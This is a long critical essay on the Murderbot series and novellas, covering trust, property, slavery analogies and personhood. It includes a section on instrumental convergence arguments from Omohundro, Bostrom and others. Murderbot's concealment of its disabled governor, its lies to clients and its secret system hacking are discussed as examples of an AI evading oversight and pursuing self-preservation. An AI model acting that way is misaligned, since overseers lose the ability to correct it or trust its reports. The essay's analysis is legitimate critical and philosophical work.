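Its later answers are more honest than they need to be. When someone asks whether it is untrue that it murdered the miners, it denies only that this is why it calls itself Murderbot. A practiced liar would have denied the killings. When Gurathin suggests that it is defective, it says "maybe", though it has no selfish reason to say so to people who are deciding whether to keep it around.

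Gurathin has also improved his argument. In the fifth episode, he accused Murderbot of planning to kill them. Now he says it might kill them because something is wrong with it. Mensah's best evidence doesn't count against this, because a friendly SecUnit that was liable to lose control would be quite likely to shoot itself when it felt that happening. The odds of 75 to 1 concern Murderbot's intentions, which could be excellent even if it is defective.

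A long safe record would help with both worries. The novella's Murderbot is much better off here because it has been free for about four years without killing its clients. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year a hostile unit has an even chance of finding an opportunity to kill that it can't resist, and a defective one has an even chance of a breakdown that kills someone. Only one in 16 of either kind would get through four years without a death. If a sound, friendly unit would almost always do so, the record multiplies the odds that Murderbot is sound and friendly by 16. One month at the same rate would multiply them by only about 1.06.

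In the series, Murderbot meets the Preservation team soon after the hack, so it has been free for far less than four years. Que dates the deaths to Murderbot's "previous assignment", which taken literally would put them close to the hack. The team would need to know whether the deaths came before or after it, because Mensah's argument relies on Murderbot having been harmless while free.

The factor of 16 for four years is too generous, because a patient impostor that got through the first year would be more likely than average to get through the second. The record is also weak evidence about a unit that would kill only if someone discovered its secret, since in the novella nobody had discovered it yet. The team would have to trust records that Murderbot could have altered, although dead clients would be hard to hide from a company that loses money on them.

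### What only viewers hear

By the eighth episode, The A.V. Club's reviewer cannot imagine Murderbot hurting any of the team, so its hints of betrayal produce no real tension. That is a fair response from a viewer who has listened to Murderbot fret about its clients for most of the season. Nobody on the team could be so confident, because they have heard a stiff, polite machine that they now know was putting on an act.

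Hearing Murderbot's thoughts might not have reassured the team, though. After the argument in the fifth episode, it looks at their hopeful faces and is glad, "mostly," that it didn't murder them. Near the end of the eighth, TV Obsessive's *Murderbot S1E8 Recap* (2025) notes, it again considers killing them. It also imagines a storyline in which it betrays them. Gurathin would have taken any of these thoughts as proof. Viewers also hear its other thoughts and see what it then does, so they learn to interpret most such thoughts as grumbling.

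### The sham betrayal

Murderbot comes back with a plan, and in the ninth episode the team has to act on it while knowing only part of it. They know that Murderbot will meet GrayCris alone, and that Gurathin and Pin-Lee will use a drone to hack GrayCris's emergency beacon and launch it. Ratthi, Bharadwaj and Arada will help from the habitat, and Mensah is supposed to wait in the hopper. They don't know that Murderbot will pretend to sell them out, or that it means to have the GrayCris party standing next to the beacon at launch.

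When Mensah asks for details, Murderbot tells her that they have to trust it if they want to survive. Gurathin objects, but he suggests only that they think of a better plan. He does catch Murderbot misleading them about their chances. According to The A.V. Club's *Murderbot proves that it really shouldn't try to be an action thriller*, Murderbot calls their chances "medium to low", and Gurathin makes it admit that this is wildly optimistic.

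The Geekiary's *Murderbot 1×09 Review* reports that GrayCris immediately tries to take control of Murderbot at the meeting, but fails because it has no working governor module. So the plan works only because of the hack that Gurathin had held against Murderbot. Murderbot then says it is tired of its ungrateful clients and has killed Gurathin, and produces a severed head as proof. The head belongs to one of GrayCris's own SecUnits, whose face nobody there recognizes.

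The scientists hear Murderbot offering to betray them and fear that the offer is sincere. The offer can't help them decide, because a real traitor would say the same things. Its lies to GrayCris are more useful evidence. Gurathin knows he is alive, so he can tell that Murderbot is deceiving GrayCris about at least one thing. Murderbot also sends GrayCris to the launchpad, where none of the team is, although a traitor could have given away their real positions.

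Recaps differ on who works out the truth. The Geekiary credits Gurathin, while Ready Steady Cut's *‘Murderbot’ Goes All-Action In Episode 9, And The Simplicity Helps It* (2025) has him and Mensah realize it independently. Gurathin has probably become good at reading Murderbot by paying so much attention to its lies, and he uses this skill to help the plan.

The plan shows that Mensah was right about Murderbot's motives, but it also supports Gurathin's complaint that the team can't rely on what Murderbot tells them. TV Obsessive's *Murderbot S1E9 Recap* (2025) says Murderbot kept the plan secret because it could predict their objections and preferred to avoid them. Those objections were about killing people, and the team had a right to raise them before the operation was under way. When they do object, Murderbot answers that GrayCris has already decided to kill them and that it can't fight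 off all of GrayCris's SecUnits, which it could have told them on the way there.

The secrecy also makes the plan more dangerous. Mensah still hopes to avoid the killing, so she flies to the launchpad and offers GrayCris information about the alien remnants in exchange for Murderbot. GrayCris's leader says she can torture it out of Mensah instead, and Mensah ends up in a gunfight beside a beacon that is about to launch. Mensah might have done the same if she had known the whole plan from the start, but the team would have had time to talk her out of it or find a use for her offer.

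Her flight answers the doubt Murderbot had about her in the fifth episode. She had little to gain by risking her life for a SecUnit that had agreed to die for the plan, so the flight is much better evidence than her promise.

Murderbot grabs her and jumps off the clifftop launchpad just before the blast. The jump gets Murderbot away from the beacon too, so it proves little by itself. But on the way down, Murderbot twists so that it will hit the ground first and she will land on top of it. No override module is taking hold this time, so fear of being controlled can't explain what it does. Telltale TV's *Murderbot Season 1 Episode 9 Review* (2025) notes that Gurathin realizes before Mensah and Pin-Lee do that Murderbot's injuries might be fatal.

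## Leased, wiped and fought over in court: the SecUnit as property

Murderbot survives the fall from the launchpad and wakes in a company laboratory in the last episode. When it asks about its clients, the two technicians running its diagnostics mock it, according to TV Obsessive's *Murderbot S1E10 Recap* (2025). Then they wipe its memory. Meanwhile, Mensah and her team demand to know where "their" SecUnit is, and the company's representatives remind them that they only rented it.

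### What the team rented

Under the contract, the company still owned the SecUnit that the scientists rented to get their insurance. Wells told Rivera that corporations classify constructs as equipment to get around the idea of enslaving humans. The corporations claim that constructs aren't human, which may be true, but she considers constructs people. In the novella, being equipment even affects where Murderbot sits. Menendez (2022) points out in *Rebel Cyborgs*, a podcast paper on the books, that Murderbot winces when Mensah has it ride in the hopper's cabin instead of the cargo bay.

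In the first episode, the scientists object to making a sentient construct work for them, but they rent the SecUnit and take it along anyway. Slaveholders in the American South often hired out people they owned, which let others use slave labor without buying anyone, and the scientists are in much the same position as those hirers. They have a better excuse than most, because the company gave them no alternative except to cancel the expedition, though they could have done that.

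The lease also means that Mensah had no legal right to promise Murderbot, in the fifth episode, that it could decide its own future. Keeping the hack secret probably broke the contract too. In the finale, after the governor module turns out not to be working, the company asks whether the team noticed anything wrong with the unit, since failing to report a fault would be a violation. The best argument for Murderbot is that it protected the team when nothing forced it to, but the scientists can't make it without admitting that they knew about the hack.

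### The injunction and the stolen copy

When Mensah offers to buy Murderbot, the company replies that it will sell her a better SecUnit. The A.V. Club's *Murderbot ends on notes of melodrama and melancholy* describes the company's people as baffled that she wants this particular one. Their offer would be reasonable for ordinary equipment, since most people whose rental car breaks down are happy to get a newer model. The company's lawyer also insists that the unit was only "sub-optimal", not "defective", presumably to avoid admitting that the company rents out defective armed guards.

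Mensah then turns to the press. MovieDelic's *Murderbot Finale Recap and Ending Explained* reports that the team accuses the company of hiding the SecUnit to bury evidence. According to TV Insider's *‘Murderbot’ Finale*, the reporters are more interested in sex robots than in the murdered scientists. One of them asks Mensah whether SexBots can marry humans on her planet.

Meanwhile, the company puts the wiped SecUnit back to work. It doesn't recognize Ratthi and pulls a weapon on him when ordered to. The company then sends it to control a crowd of protesting workers, where a flashback to the dead miners disables it and the workers beat it. TV Obsessive takes this as a hint that the company had also ordered it to attack the 57 miners, who might have been on strike, but admits the episode doesn't make this explicit.

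After this failure, the company sends Murderbot to the acid bath. In the novella, the company had purged Murderbot's memory after the earlier deaths instead of scrapping it, and UNC Charlotte course notes quote the explanation that "We're too expensive to destroy." Both decisions make sense for a business protecting an investment, since a wiped SecUnit can earn back its cost if it works again but probably can't if it freezes in front of a crowd.

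Pin-Lee arrives with the injunction seconds before Murderbot would have gone into the acid. The team is preparing a lawsuit over the company's help to GrayCris, and Murderbot is evidence in it. Real courts can also order one side in a lawsuit not to destroy evidence the other side needs. Such an order would protect a wrecked hopper or a data drive equally well, so Pin-Lee doesn't have to persuade anyone that Murderbot is a person. A court in the Corporation Rim would almost certainly have ruled that it is equipment.

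But an order to preserve evidence protects Murderbot only while it is needed for the case. To keep it safe after that, the team has to own it, and Mensah later tells Murderbot that they have purchased its contract. The company probably changed its mind more because of the lawsuit than out of any new respect for Murderbot. "You mean I'm… off-inventory?" Murderbot asks. It is, but every other SecUnit remains on the inventory, and the case sets no precedent for freeing them.

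Abolitionists argued about this kind of rescue. In 1846, English supporters of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, paid his legal owner to free him. Some of his allies objected that the payment recognized a right to own people. Douglass answered that they were confusing buying men into slavery with buying them out of it. His answer also applies to Mensah, who pays the company because it has the power to destroy Murderbot. Paying doesn't commit her to thinking that the company had any right to do so.

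The injunction saves only Murderbot's body. To find its memory, Gurathin pressures his former drug dealer Landers, who now works in data security, into giving him access to the company's data. He reasons that the company won't delete the memory until it has searched it for anything valuable. He finds nothing when he searches for recently wiped SecUnits, so he searches for *Sanctuary Moon* instead, traces the episodes to Murderbot's files and downloads its memory into his augmented brain, which makes him sick.

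The memory that the company's technicians wiped survives because the company mines recordings for profit. Gurathin's part in the rescue goes beyond property and evidence law, since he takes data that the company considers its own. Without him, the team would still have had a lawful claim to the SecUnit, but it wouldn't have known them.

The series added most of this. Inverse notes that the purchase happens more or less offscreen in the novella. The A.V. Club found the race to the acid bath a manufactured conflict. The last-second arrival is contrived, but the rest of the added plot shows what ownership allows. The company erases Murderbot's mind, sends it to fight workers and orders its destruction, all apparently as routine business.

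### Is the restored Murderbot the same one?

The A.V. Club calls the restoration a "plug-and-play resurrection" and notes that nobody seems to need to hack the new governor module. The restoration is so easy that the characters never ask whether they have brought Murderbot back or made a copy of it.

Philosophers who ask what makes someone the same person over time usually look to memory and other mental traits, or to the body. Murderbot has a good claim on both grounds, since its old memories are back in its old body. If Gurathin had loaded those memories into a different SecUnit, the two criteria would conflict. If he had loaded them into two, each would remember saving Mensah, although only one SecUnit had done it. He did neither, so it is reasonable to call the result Murderbot.

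The wiped SecUnit is more naturally seen as Murderbot with severe amnesia than as a new individual in Murderbot's body. The flashback suggests that something of its past survived the wipe, as it does in the books, where purges can't reach a construct's organic parts. If it was a new individual, then Gurathin overwrote it when he restored Murderbot's memories. Nobody seems to ask whether it wants those memories back, including the bad ones, but it could hardly have made an informed choice without them. Doctors face a similar problem with unconscious patients and do what they think the patient would have wanted.

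### From owner to guardian

Once Murderbot is itself again, Mensah tells it that she will be its legal guardian on Preservation. She makes the same offer at the end of the novella and says it could study anything it wants. Murderbot reflects that "guardian is a nicer word than owner". Menendez reads this line as an acknowledgment that Preservation still wouldn't give it full autonomy.

In ordinary law, at least, an owner can sell or scrap her property for her own benefit, while a guardian has to act in the interest of the person in her care. But people normally have guardians because they are children or can't manage their own affairs. Murderbot, which has just outwitted a corporation, would get one because it is a construct, whatever its abilities. That is hard to defend if Preservation really regards constructs as people.

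Constructs evidently lack full citizenship in Preservation, though Brett's description of it as a place where they enjoy rights and distinct identities is fair by comparison with the Corporation Rim. In *Exit Strategy*, Mensah tells Murderbot about a small movement for full citizenship for constructs and high-level bots, and suggests that Murderbot could help by telling its story in a documentary. The publisher's blurb for the book calls Mensah Murderbot's "former owner (protector? friend?)", which captures how unclear their relationship is.

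Pin-Lee takes a more practical approach in the same book. She gives Murderbot money and fake identity cards so that it can leave whenever it likes, and tells it that it isn't a prisoner or a pet. Menendez thinks this influences its later decision to trust the Preservation humans. The gift also fills a gap in the guardianship, because a ward without money or papers depends on even a kind guardian's continued goodwill.

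The first season has no such scene, and Murderbot turns down the team's offer. The A.V. Club accepts that Mensah means the guardianship lovingly but still considers it a limit on Murderbot's free will.

### What Wells says the story is about

In April 2024, Wells gave the lecture at the 47th annual Jack Williamson Lectureship at Eastern New Mexico University (2024). According to *Achieving personhood, escaping slavery and defending bodily autonomy* (Grossberg, 2025), she said in the lecture that she found it very weird that many readers considered *All Systems Red* a cute robot story, because she thought she was writing "about slavery and personhood and bodily autonomy".

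Wells gave the example of a review of *Artificial Condition* in a major publication. The reviewer wondered why Murderbot was so wary of humans when they were all so nice to it. A character in the novella is a ComfortUnit, which Murderbot calls a sexbot, and Wells remarked that perhaps this had been too subtle.

She then argued that slavery has been part of robot stories from the start. Liptak's *Machine revolt* quotes her as saying that the first story to use the word "robot" in English was *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about artificial beings who rebel against the corporation that created them to serve humans. The word comes from the Czech *robota*, which Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* translates as unpaid labor. Čapek's robots are more like Wells's constructs than metal machines, and the science fiction writer MacLeod (2011) describes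 them as quasi-organic. He also hears a loud echo of the Russian Revolution in their leaflets to all the robots of the world, so the play is about workers as well as slaves.

Wells said that Čapek clearly opposed enslaving sentient beings, but that many later writers excuse it if humans created the being solely to serve them. In many of these stories, the machine objects and goes on a murderous rampage, and brave humans have to defeat it. Čapek's robots also destroy their masters, as MacLeod notes, but Wells objects that later writers treat the masters as the wronged party.

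She supported this point by quoting Ann Leckie, whose *Ancillary* novels have a ship's artificial intelligence as their heroine. In the passage, reproduced on Freethought Blogs, Leckie says that the "AI takes over" plot is basically a slave revolt in which the slaves have become super-powerful villains. Leckie thinks such stories do real-world harm because they teach audiences to see oppressed people who seek justice as a threat to everyone's existence.

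This helps explain why people in the Corporation Rim are so afraid of rogues. Wells attributes their fear mainly to guilt, because people who know how they have treated SecUnits expect revenge. She makes this argument in a *New Scientist* essay, which Kowatek reposted in *Sci-fi author Martha Wells, author of the Murderbot series*.

Leckie's description doesn't fit every story about dangerous machines, because a slave revolt requires beings with interests that their owners have violated. A reader commenting at Freethought Blogs thought a more likely disaster was a machine that turns a huge chunk of the world's resources into some stupid widget because nobody tested its instructions properly. Such a machine needn't resent anyone, and stopping it wouldn't mean putting down a revolt. Guilt can't be the whole explanation in Wells's world either, because SecUnits are heavily armed and some have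 killed clients after someone else hijacked them.

### Anti-corporate and libertarian readings

Most critics who write about the politics of Murderbot read it as an attack on corporations. *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* compares it with Ridley Scott's 1982 film, in which a corporation makes humanlike "replicants" for military, industrial and sexual slavery. The film tests whether the replicants are really people. The essay argues that Wells rejects the division between human and machine and looks more closely at how capitalism affects who counts as a person.

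Menendez makes a related argument against technological posthumanism, the theory that intelligent machines will replace humans as the carriers of progress. In Wells's future, machines have surpassed human minds, but companies still rent them out. Technology has neither saved nor destroyed humanity, because the people who profit from it have kept the old system going. Menendez finds hope in constructs freeing each other, as when Murderbot frees the ComfortUnit and later gives another SecUnit the code to disable its module.

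The finale's protest scene supports this reading. Brett notes that the series' corporations treat the people who serve them as expendable property, much as they treat constructs. The protesters attack the SecUnit because it represents the company, and The A.V. Club observes that they don't know it is as much a victim as they are. The company has set one group it exploits against another. The workers' anger is understandable, but they direct it at a SecUnit that had no choice about being there.

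Libertarians like the story too. The Libertarian Futurist Society, which gives the Prometheus Awards for fiction about freedom, made the first four novellas a joint Best Novel finalist in 2019. Its founder, Michael Grossberg, argues that Murderbot's escape illustrates the libertarian principles of self-ownership and nonaggression. On this view, people may do anything except use force or fraud against others, and a company that controls a thinking being through pain is using force. In a second essay, *Apple TV’s entertaining adaptation of Wells’ Murderbot stories reflects their libertarian themes*, he writes that the series' mega-corporation has government-like powers and often crosses the line from free enterprise into coercion.

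Both sides agree that nobody may own Murderbot, but the human workers are a harder case for Grossberg. They signed contracts, and someone who bases freedom on voluntary agreement could conclude that the workers have to honor them. Wells told Rivera about a group in *Rogue Protocol* who had to sell themselves for contract labor without really knowing what it would involve. A libertarian could answer that this isn't a real agreement, or that companies which rule whole regions of space don't operate in a free market. Both answers are reasonable, but both imply that signing a contract doesn't settle whether someone is free.

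Wells herself is closer to the anti-corporate side. She told Rivera that she hadn't set out to criticize capitalism, but that only an unrestrained form of it could have produced Murderbot. While creating the Corporation Rim, she was afraid of unions losing power and corporations gaining the status of persons. She wanted to limit corporate control over the resources people need to be independent, but didn't object to small companies. Grossberg is right that Wells cares a lot about individual rights, but Wells thinks protecting them requires more restrictions on business than many libertarians would accept.

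### Building machines that nobody can wrong

In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should build and treat robots as servants they own, and that robot makers have a duty to ensure that owners owe their robots nothing. Designers choose a robot's goals, so they can avoid making one that ownership would harm. She worried that treating robots as persons would divert attention and resources from humans and let people shift responsibility for what their machines do. She later acknowledged that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history.

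Wells objects to stories that create someone with feelings and then excuse their slavery by claiming they were made to serve. Bryson wants designers not to create such a being in the first place. Owning a machine with no feelings or interests would wrong it no more than owning a dishwasher wrongs the dishwasher.

Bryson's argument is therefore also a criticism of the company. The commenter who worried about widgets could think of no reason except "some weird form of cybernetic sadism" to build a machine for a task and give it the agency to resent that task. In the books, the reason is mostly money. According to Menendez, the company puts human brain tissue in constructs because it makes their minds more flexible and costs less. It then needs a governor module to suppress the resulting resentment. If the company had followed Bryson's advice, it would have used a bot with no wish to be elsewhere,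 provided it could build one that did the job.

The advice doesn't help Murderbot, who already exists. Bryson has also recommended backing up robots' minds so that nobody has to risk a life to save one, but the finale shows why a backup isn't enough for a being like Murderbot. The company had a copy of Murderbot's memory the whole time, which made the rescue possible, but it was still unacceptable to wipe Murderbot and march it into a crowd.

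It is also hard to decide whether a particular machine has interests. Wells told Rivera that people claim animals differ from us because they can't do something, then choose a new test when they find an animal that can. She expects people to do the same with machine intelligence as long as they benefit from treating it as a thing. She may well be right about the motive, and in the Corporation Rim the company that profits from SecUnits also classifies them. But her argument shows only that owners are bad judges, not that any given machine has interests. A critic could add that some companies might profit from convincing customers that a machine does.

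Amritesh's review in Strange Horizons goes further, arguing that personhood *is* recognition from those who benefit most from denying it. This describes legal personhood in the Corporation Rim well, but as a general claim it gives the owners too much power. It would mean that the company did Murderbot no wrong as long as it refused to recognize Murderbot as a person, even though Murderbot could feel the module's punishments before anyone on Preservation had heard of it.

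### Does the comparison cheapen slavery?

The philosopher Sofia Jeppsson argues in *The failed analogy of oppressed AIs in science fiction* (2024) that oppressed machines make a poor analogy for oppressed people, first because the oppressors in each case justify themselves differently. In many robot stories, the humans doubt that the robot is sentient, meaning that it has any experiences at all. Racists and misogynists have called their victims irrational or brutish, but they have rarely doubted that their victims have experiences. Someone who humiliates or punishes people, or calls them "uppity", assumes that they have minds.

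She also objects that fictional robots are too perfect. They tend to be smarter, stronger and better-looking than their oppressors, so the prejudice against them looks merely stupid. Real oppression damages people in ways that help oppressors justify it. When a society denies a group an education, others mistake the resulting ignorance for stupidity. Stories about flawless robots leave this out and let viewers feel sure they would never be prejudiced themselves.

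The first objection is much weaker against *Murderbot* than against the stories Jeppsson mainly has in mind. Drunken miners torment Murderbot, technicians mock it, and the governor module punishes it with pain, which would be pointless if it felt nothing. Jeppsson exempts Leckie's *Ancillary* novels from this criticism because their empire separates citizens from noncitizens regardless of who is sentient. The Corporation Rim deserves the same exemption, since the company can own SecUnits without believing that they feel nothing.

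Her point about perfection is partly right. Murderbot is stronger than any human and has Skarsgård's looks, and another commenter at Freethought Blogs complained that it is superhumanly better than everyone around it except for its anxiety. But the cycle she describes does appear in the show. Menendez points out that corporations build SecUnits to kill and also make shows that portray them as murderous villains. Murderbot has watched those shows and half believes them, which is one reason it has to go back and find out what it did to the miners.

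None of this entirely answers the worry that the comparison cheapens human slavery. Slaveholders in the Americas took people from their homes and sold children away from their parents. Murderbot has never had a home or a family to lose, and its story is mostly a comedy. It is also uncomfortable to use machines to represent people whom slaveholders treated as tools. Everything Is Horrible praises Benjanun Sriduangkaew's novel *Machine's Last Testament* (2020) for making its machines stand for systems of oppression instead of the oppressed.

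Wells's best defense is that Murderbot is, within the story, a person whom a company owns, and not only a symbol for someone else. Calling that slavery describes its situation without claiming that it has suffered everything enslaved human beings suffered. The series also includes human workers in bondage, so Murderbot doesn't have to represent them, but they get much less attention. The A.V. Club complains that viewers learn more about the romantic arrangements of Pin-Lee, Arada and Ratthi than about life in the Corporation Rim, and the protesters who beat Murderbot get one scene.

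## What it does with its freedom: soap operas, work and leaving

People in the Corporation Rim believe a free SecUnit would want to kill them. In the *New Scientist* essay that Kowatek reposted, Wells writes that one of her goals in *All Systems Red* was to think about what a machine intelligence would actually want, rather than what humans think it would want. She concedes there is no real way to know.

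In her version, freedom confuses Murderbot at first. It has never made its own decisions about how to behave, and it doesn't know what to do next or whether it could go anywhere without someone hunting it down. So it searches the feed, the Corporation Rim's version of the internet, for the first time without a human watching. It finds shows it can download and prefers this comforting escape to a killing rampage. Brett notes that in the series, it discovers the shows right after naming itself. Skarsgård told WBUR that it started to plan great adventures but procrastinated and got addicted to soap operas.

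Brett compares Murderbot with other artificial beings in fiction. R2-D2 serves humans without question, the Terminator tries to destroy them, and Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, wants to be more like them. Murderbot wants to be left alone with its shows rather than serve, rule or become human, but it keeps stopping to save people.

### What *Sanctuary Moon* is for

In the series, *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon* has 2,797 episodes, and most characters who mention it think it is garbage. Murderbot calls it "premium quality entertainment". Chris Weitz said in TV Insider's *‘New Moon’ Director Chris Weitz on How ‘Twilight’ Fandom Inspired ‘Murderbot’* that escapism has a bad reputation but is valuable to Murderbot as a release for emotions it has trouble regulating.

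The soap also gives Murderbot things to say. Reactor's *Premium Quality Entertainment* (2025) points out that the lines Murderbot uses to calm Arada come from a scene where two absurdly costumed actors overact. Arada probably hasn't seen it, so she hears sincere questions from a kind person. Wells's essay explains that Murderbot's earlier contracts showed it humans only at their worst, trapped, frightened and hurting each other, so it had to learn elsewhere how people comfort someone.

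Soap operas are an unreliable guide, though. Murderbot borrows plots involving a character named Kogi at DeltFall and again when it stalls GrayCris in the ninth episode, and neither works perfectly. It had learned from serials what to say to a frightened person, but not how real people react to a killing. After it shoots Leebeebee, the scientists' horror hurts and confuses it, because characters in serials are always grateful when someone gets rid of a villain.

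In the sixth episode, Murderbot's soap opera habit does both harm and good. When the hopper needs repairs, Murderbot has to admit that it deleted the manual to make room for more *Sanctuary Moon*. Mensah panics, and Murderbot plays her the episode with the breathing exercise. Reactor argues that she probably wouldn't have listened if it had simply told her to breathe. She sees it breathing along with the characters, though it doesn't need to, and joins in. Once she is calm, she can help when Murderbot collapses from a loss of fluids, and this gives it the idea of repairing the hopper with fibers from its own spinal cord.

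Murderbot also uses the soap in fights. While the enemy SecUnit is fitting the override module, Murderbot sings the theme song to distract it and gains a few seconds to reboot. In the ninth episode, Murderbot uploads its whole media library into another SecUnit. Reactor's essay says this makes the other unit's head explode, but one reader who had rewatched the scene many times replied that the upload only distracts the unit long enough for Murderbot to shoot it.

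### Making a bad show that is also good

Engadget notes that Wells's novella only refers to *Sanctuary Moon*, so the Weitzes had to invent most of the soap. They made it a parody of classic science fiction, above all the original *Star Trek*, with gaudy costumes and heavily saturated sets. John Cho plays a starship captain who romances a navigation robot, played by DeWanda Wise. Inverse finds the robot perhaps the most interesting character in the soap because she gives Murderbot an artificial being to watch, which the novella doesn't quite do.

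In Gizmodo's *Murderbot’s Main Character Is Both Killing Machine and Sci-Fi Nerd*, Chris Weitz said they had put every "maximalist instinct" that wasn't right for *Murderbot* into the soap. The soap Murderbot escapes into therefore looks far brighter than its working life.

Paul Weitz said in Reactor's *Murderbot Showrunners Chris & Paul Weitz* (2025) that the soap opera Murderbot loves had to have something good about it, because Murderbot isn't an idiot. He compared the soap to opera and to the films of David Lynch, in which a scene can have the exaggerated emotion of a soap opera and still be art.

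Reactor's essayist had imagined something closer to *Star Trek* crossed with *Law & Order* but loved the result. The essayist also thought the series teased Murderbot's obsession without mocking it. Some commenters on the essay had expected a different show. One had expected a historical saga from the title and found a *Star Trek* pastiche a strange choice.

Strange Horizons argues that the soap is peripheral to the novella's plot but essential to the series, where Murderbot learns to care through fiction. That describes the sixth episode well, but fiction can't be the whole explanation, because people in the Corporation Rim also watch *Strife in the Galaxy*, a melodrama in which SecUnits give speeches about their autonomy, and still treat real SecUnits badly.

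### Why a modest goal might not be safe

Even a machine that mainly wants to watch television might be dangerous, for a reason the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave in a paper about a chess-playing robot. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains that a robot can't play chess after someone turns it off, so by its own standards it should try hard to prevent that. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to take other people's. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though it has nothing against anyone.

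In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include staying alive, acquiring resources and keeping one's final goals from changing. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep using resources. If it wants exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then use more resources to check its count again and again. Each check is less useful than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

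Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea more precise by treating an agent's final goals as random, to represent an observer's ignorance of them. In an invented example, Murderbot's story can end in an acid bath, in a quiet career as a guard or in a life on distant ships. If the company discovers the hack, only the acid bath is left. If Murderbot stays hidden, it can choose either of the others. An observer who knows nothing about its tastes should think each ending equally likely to be its favorite, so the chance that hiding suits it better is 2/3. If hiding left *n* endings open and discovery left one, the chance would be *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 91 percent for ten.

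Murderbot does much of what we would expect from this argument. It hides its freedom, lies to its clients and secretly hacks the habitat's central system. Deleting the manual is a very small case of taking resources, since Murderbot used storage space that the team turned out to need. Like Omohundro's robot, it meant no harm.

Deleting the manual was also bad planning. An agent that cared only about watching as much as possible would have kept it, because it can't watch anything if it dies on the planet. Murderbot acted more like someone who clears space on a phone without looking closely at what they're deleting.

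Murderbot's viewing might also remind some people of wireheading, which Omohundro discusses in the talk. The term comes from rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centers with a button and kept pressing it instead of eating. A chess robot whose goal is to raise its win counter could similarly change the number without playing. Murderbot differs from the rats because it stops watching when its clients are in danger. It even shot itself to protect them, which would make no sense if it only wanted to stay alive and see the next episode.

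### Does the story explain its restraint?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue power even when it would be useful. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses its own.

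Murderbot fits his objection well. It let Gurathin go after he exposed the hack, so it evidently had goals besides protecting its secret and its time to watch soap operas. Wells only partly explains where those goals came from.

The best explanation in the story for why Murderbot doesn't try to rule anyone is that it would fail. Bostrom acknowledges that agents may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if they have no easy way to do so, or if their rivals are as strong as they are. A single SecUnit in a region ruled by companies is in that position. Even in its sham betrayal, it asks GrayCris to list it as destroyed inventory so that nobody will look for it. But this reason would disappear if Murderbot became much stronger. Tarsney likewise thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

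Murderbot also dislikes dealing with people, and ruling them would involve a lot of that. This explains why it doesn't want to be in charge, but not why it doesn't get rid of them, which it sometimes fantasizes about.

The main reason it doesn't is that it cares about some of them, which the story assumes more than it explains. One possible cause is the human neural tissue in its head. Bostrom says that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Murderbot isn't a copy of anyone, but the tissue could have a similar effect, which would explain why it gets embarrassed, grows fond of people and loves a trashy show. If so, Murderbot is weak evidence against Omohundro and Bostrom, whose examples are machines that have such motives only if somebody builds them in.

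Wells also seems to have only partly achieved her aim. She avoided the two most common guesses about what a machine would want, but Murderbot wants comfort, privacy and a good series, as many humans do, and she has said that she put a lot of herself into the character. This is partly excusable because, in her premise, a construct was never wholly a machine.

### Checking the perimeter

In the finale, after Gurathin restores Murderbot's memory, the team invites it to live on Preservation as a free agent with Mensah as its guardian. Mensah says it can do whatever it wants. That night Gurathin finds it leaving and offers to show it around its new home. It answers that it needs to check the perimeter. There is no perimeter to check, and he lets it go. Gizmodo takes "the perimeter" to mean whatever lies beyond the team's kind but slightly suffocating embrace.

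It then steals an unattended bag and disguises itself as an augmented human. To get a ride on a cargo ship, it imitates a happy servant bot from one of its serials and offers the bot that runs the ship its collection of shows. Its first role as a free being is still that of a servant, but it chose the role and can drop it when it likes.

Telltale TV's *Murderbot Season 1 Episode 10 Review* (2025) observes that the finale takes away Murderbot's main function, to serve. Work had been its cover but had become more than that. By the end of the ninth episode, it admits to itself that the scientists are its clients by choice as well as by contract. On a peaceful planet they would hardly need a guard, so staying with them would mean giving up the one thing it knew how to do for them.

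In the closing voiceover, which TV Obsessive suggests has become a message to Mensah, Murderbot says it doesn't know what it wants, but it knows it doesn't want "anyone to tell me what I want" or make its decisions, not even its favorite human. Bourke (2017), reviewing the novella when it came out, called this determination the book's "thematic and emotional core".

The novella reaches this point much faster. Pajiba's *How Murderbot Beefed Up the Plot for the Season Finale* counts only eight pages between the climax and the end. Mensah buys the contract, everyone assumes that Murderbot should want freedom on Preservation, and it sneaks out at night and boards a cargo ship. The longer rescue in the series makes the offer harder to refuse, because Murderbot now owes these people a lot. Viewers also expect a happy ending, but nobody has asked Murderbot whether it is happy, as Sci-Fi Bulletin's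 *Murderbot’s evolution continues…* points out.

Nobody on the team wants to control Murderbot, and Mensah surely means what she says. But Murderbot has had little practice at wanting things, and on Preservation it would be learning to do so among people who already have a firm idea of a good life, which involves living together and talking about feelings. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people form to fit the options they have. If Murderbot came to enjoy life on Preservation, it might be hard to tell whether it had found out what it liked or had become what its friends hoped it would be. Ratthi is kind, but Murderbot has already found his plans for it exhausting.

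Chris Weitz told TV Insider that Murderbot doesn't want to be "the cuddly, friendly robot" and has to leave to understand itself. His brother went further and said it was wrong to ask Murderbot to join the group. That seems too harsh, since there is nothing wrong with an invitation that someone is free to decline, though the team was wrong to assume Murderbot would accept.

Murderbot could have handled its departure better too. It could have stayed for a month before leaving, or told Mensah in person instead of letting her wake up and find it gone. But telling her would have meant a long conversation with six affectionate people about what was best for it, which it probably wanted to avoid.

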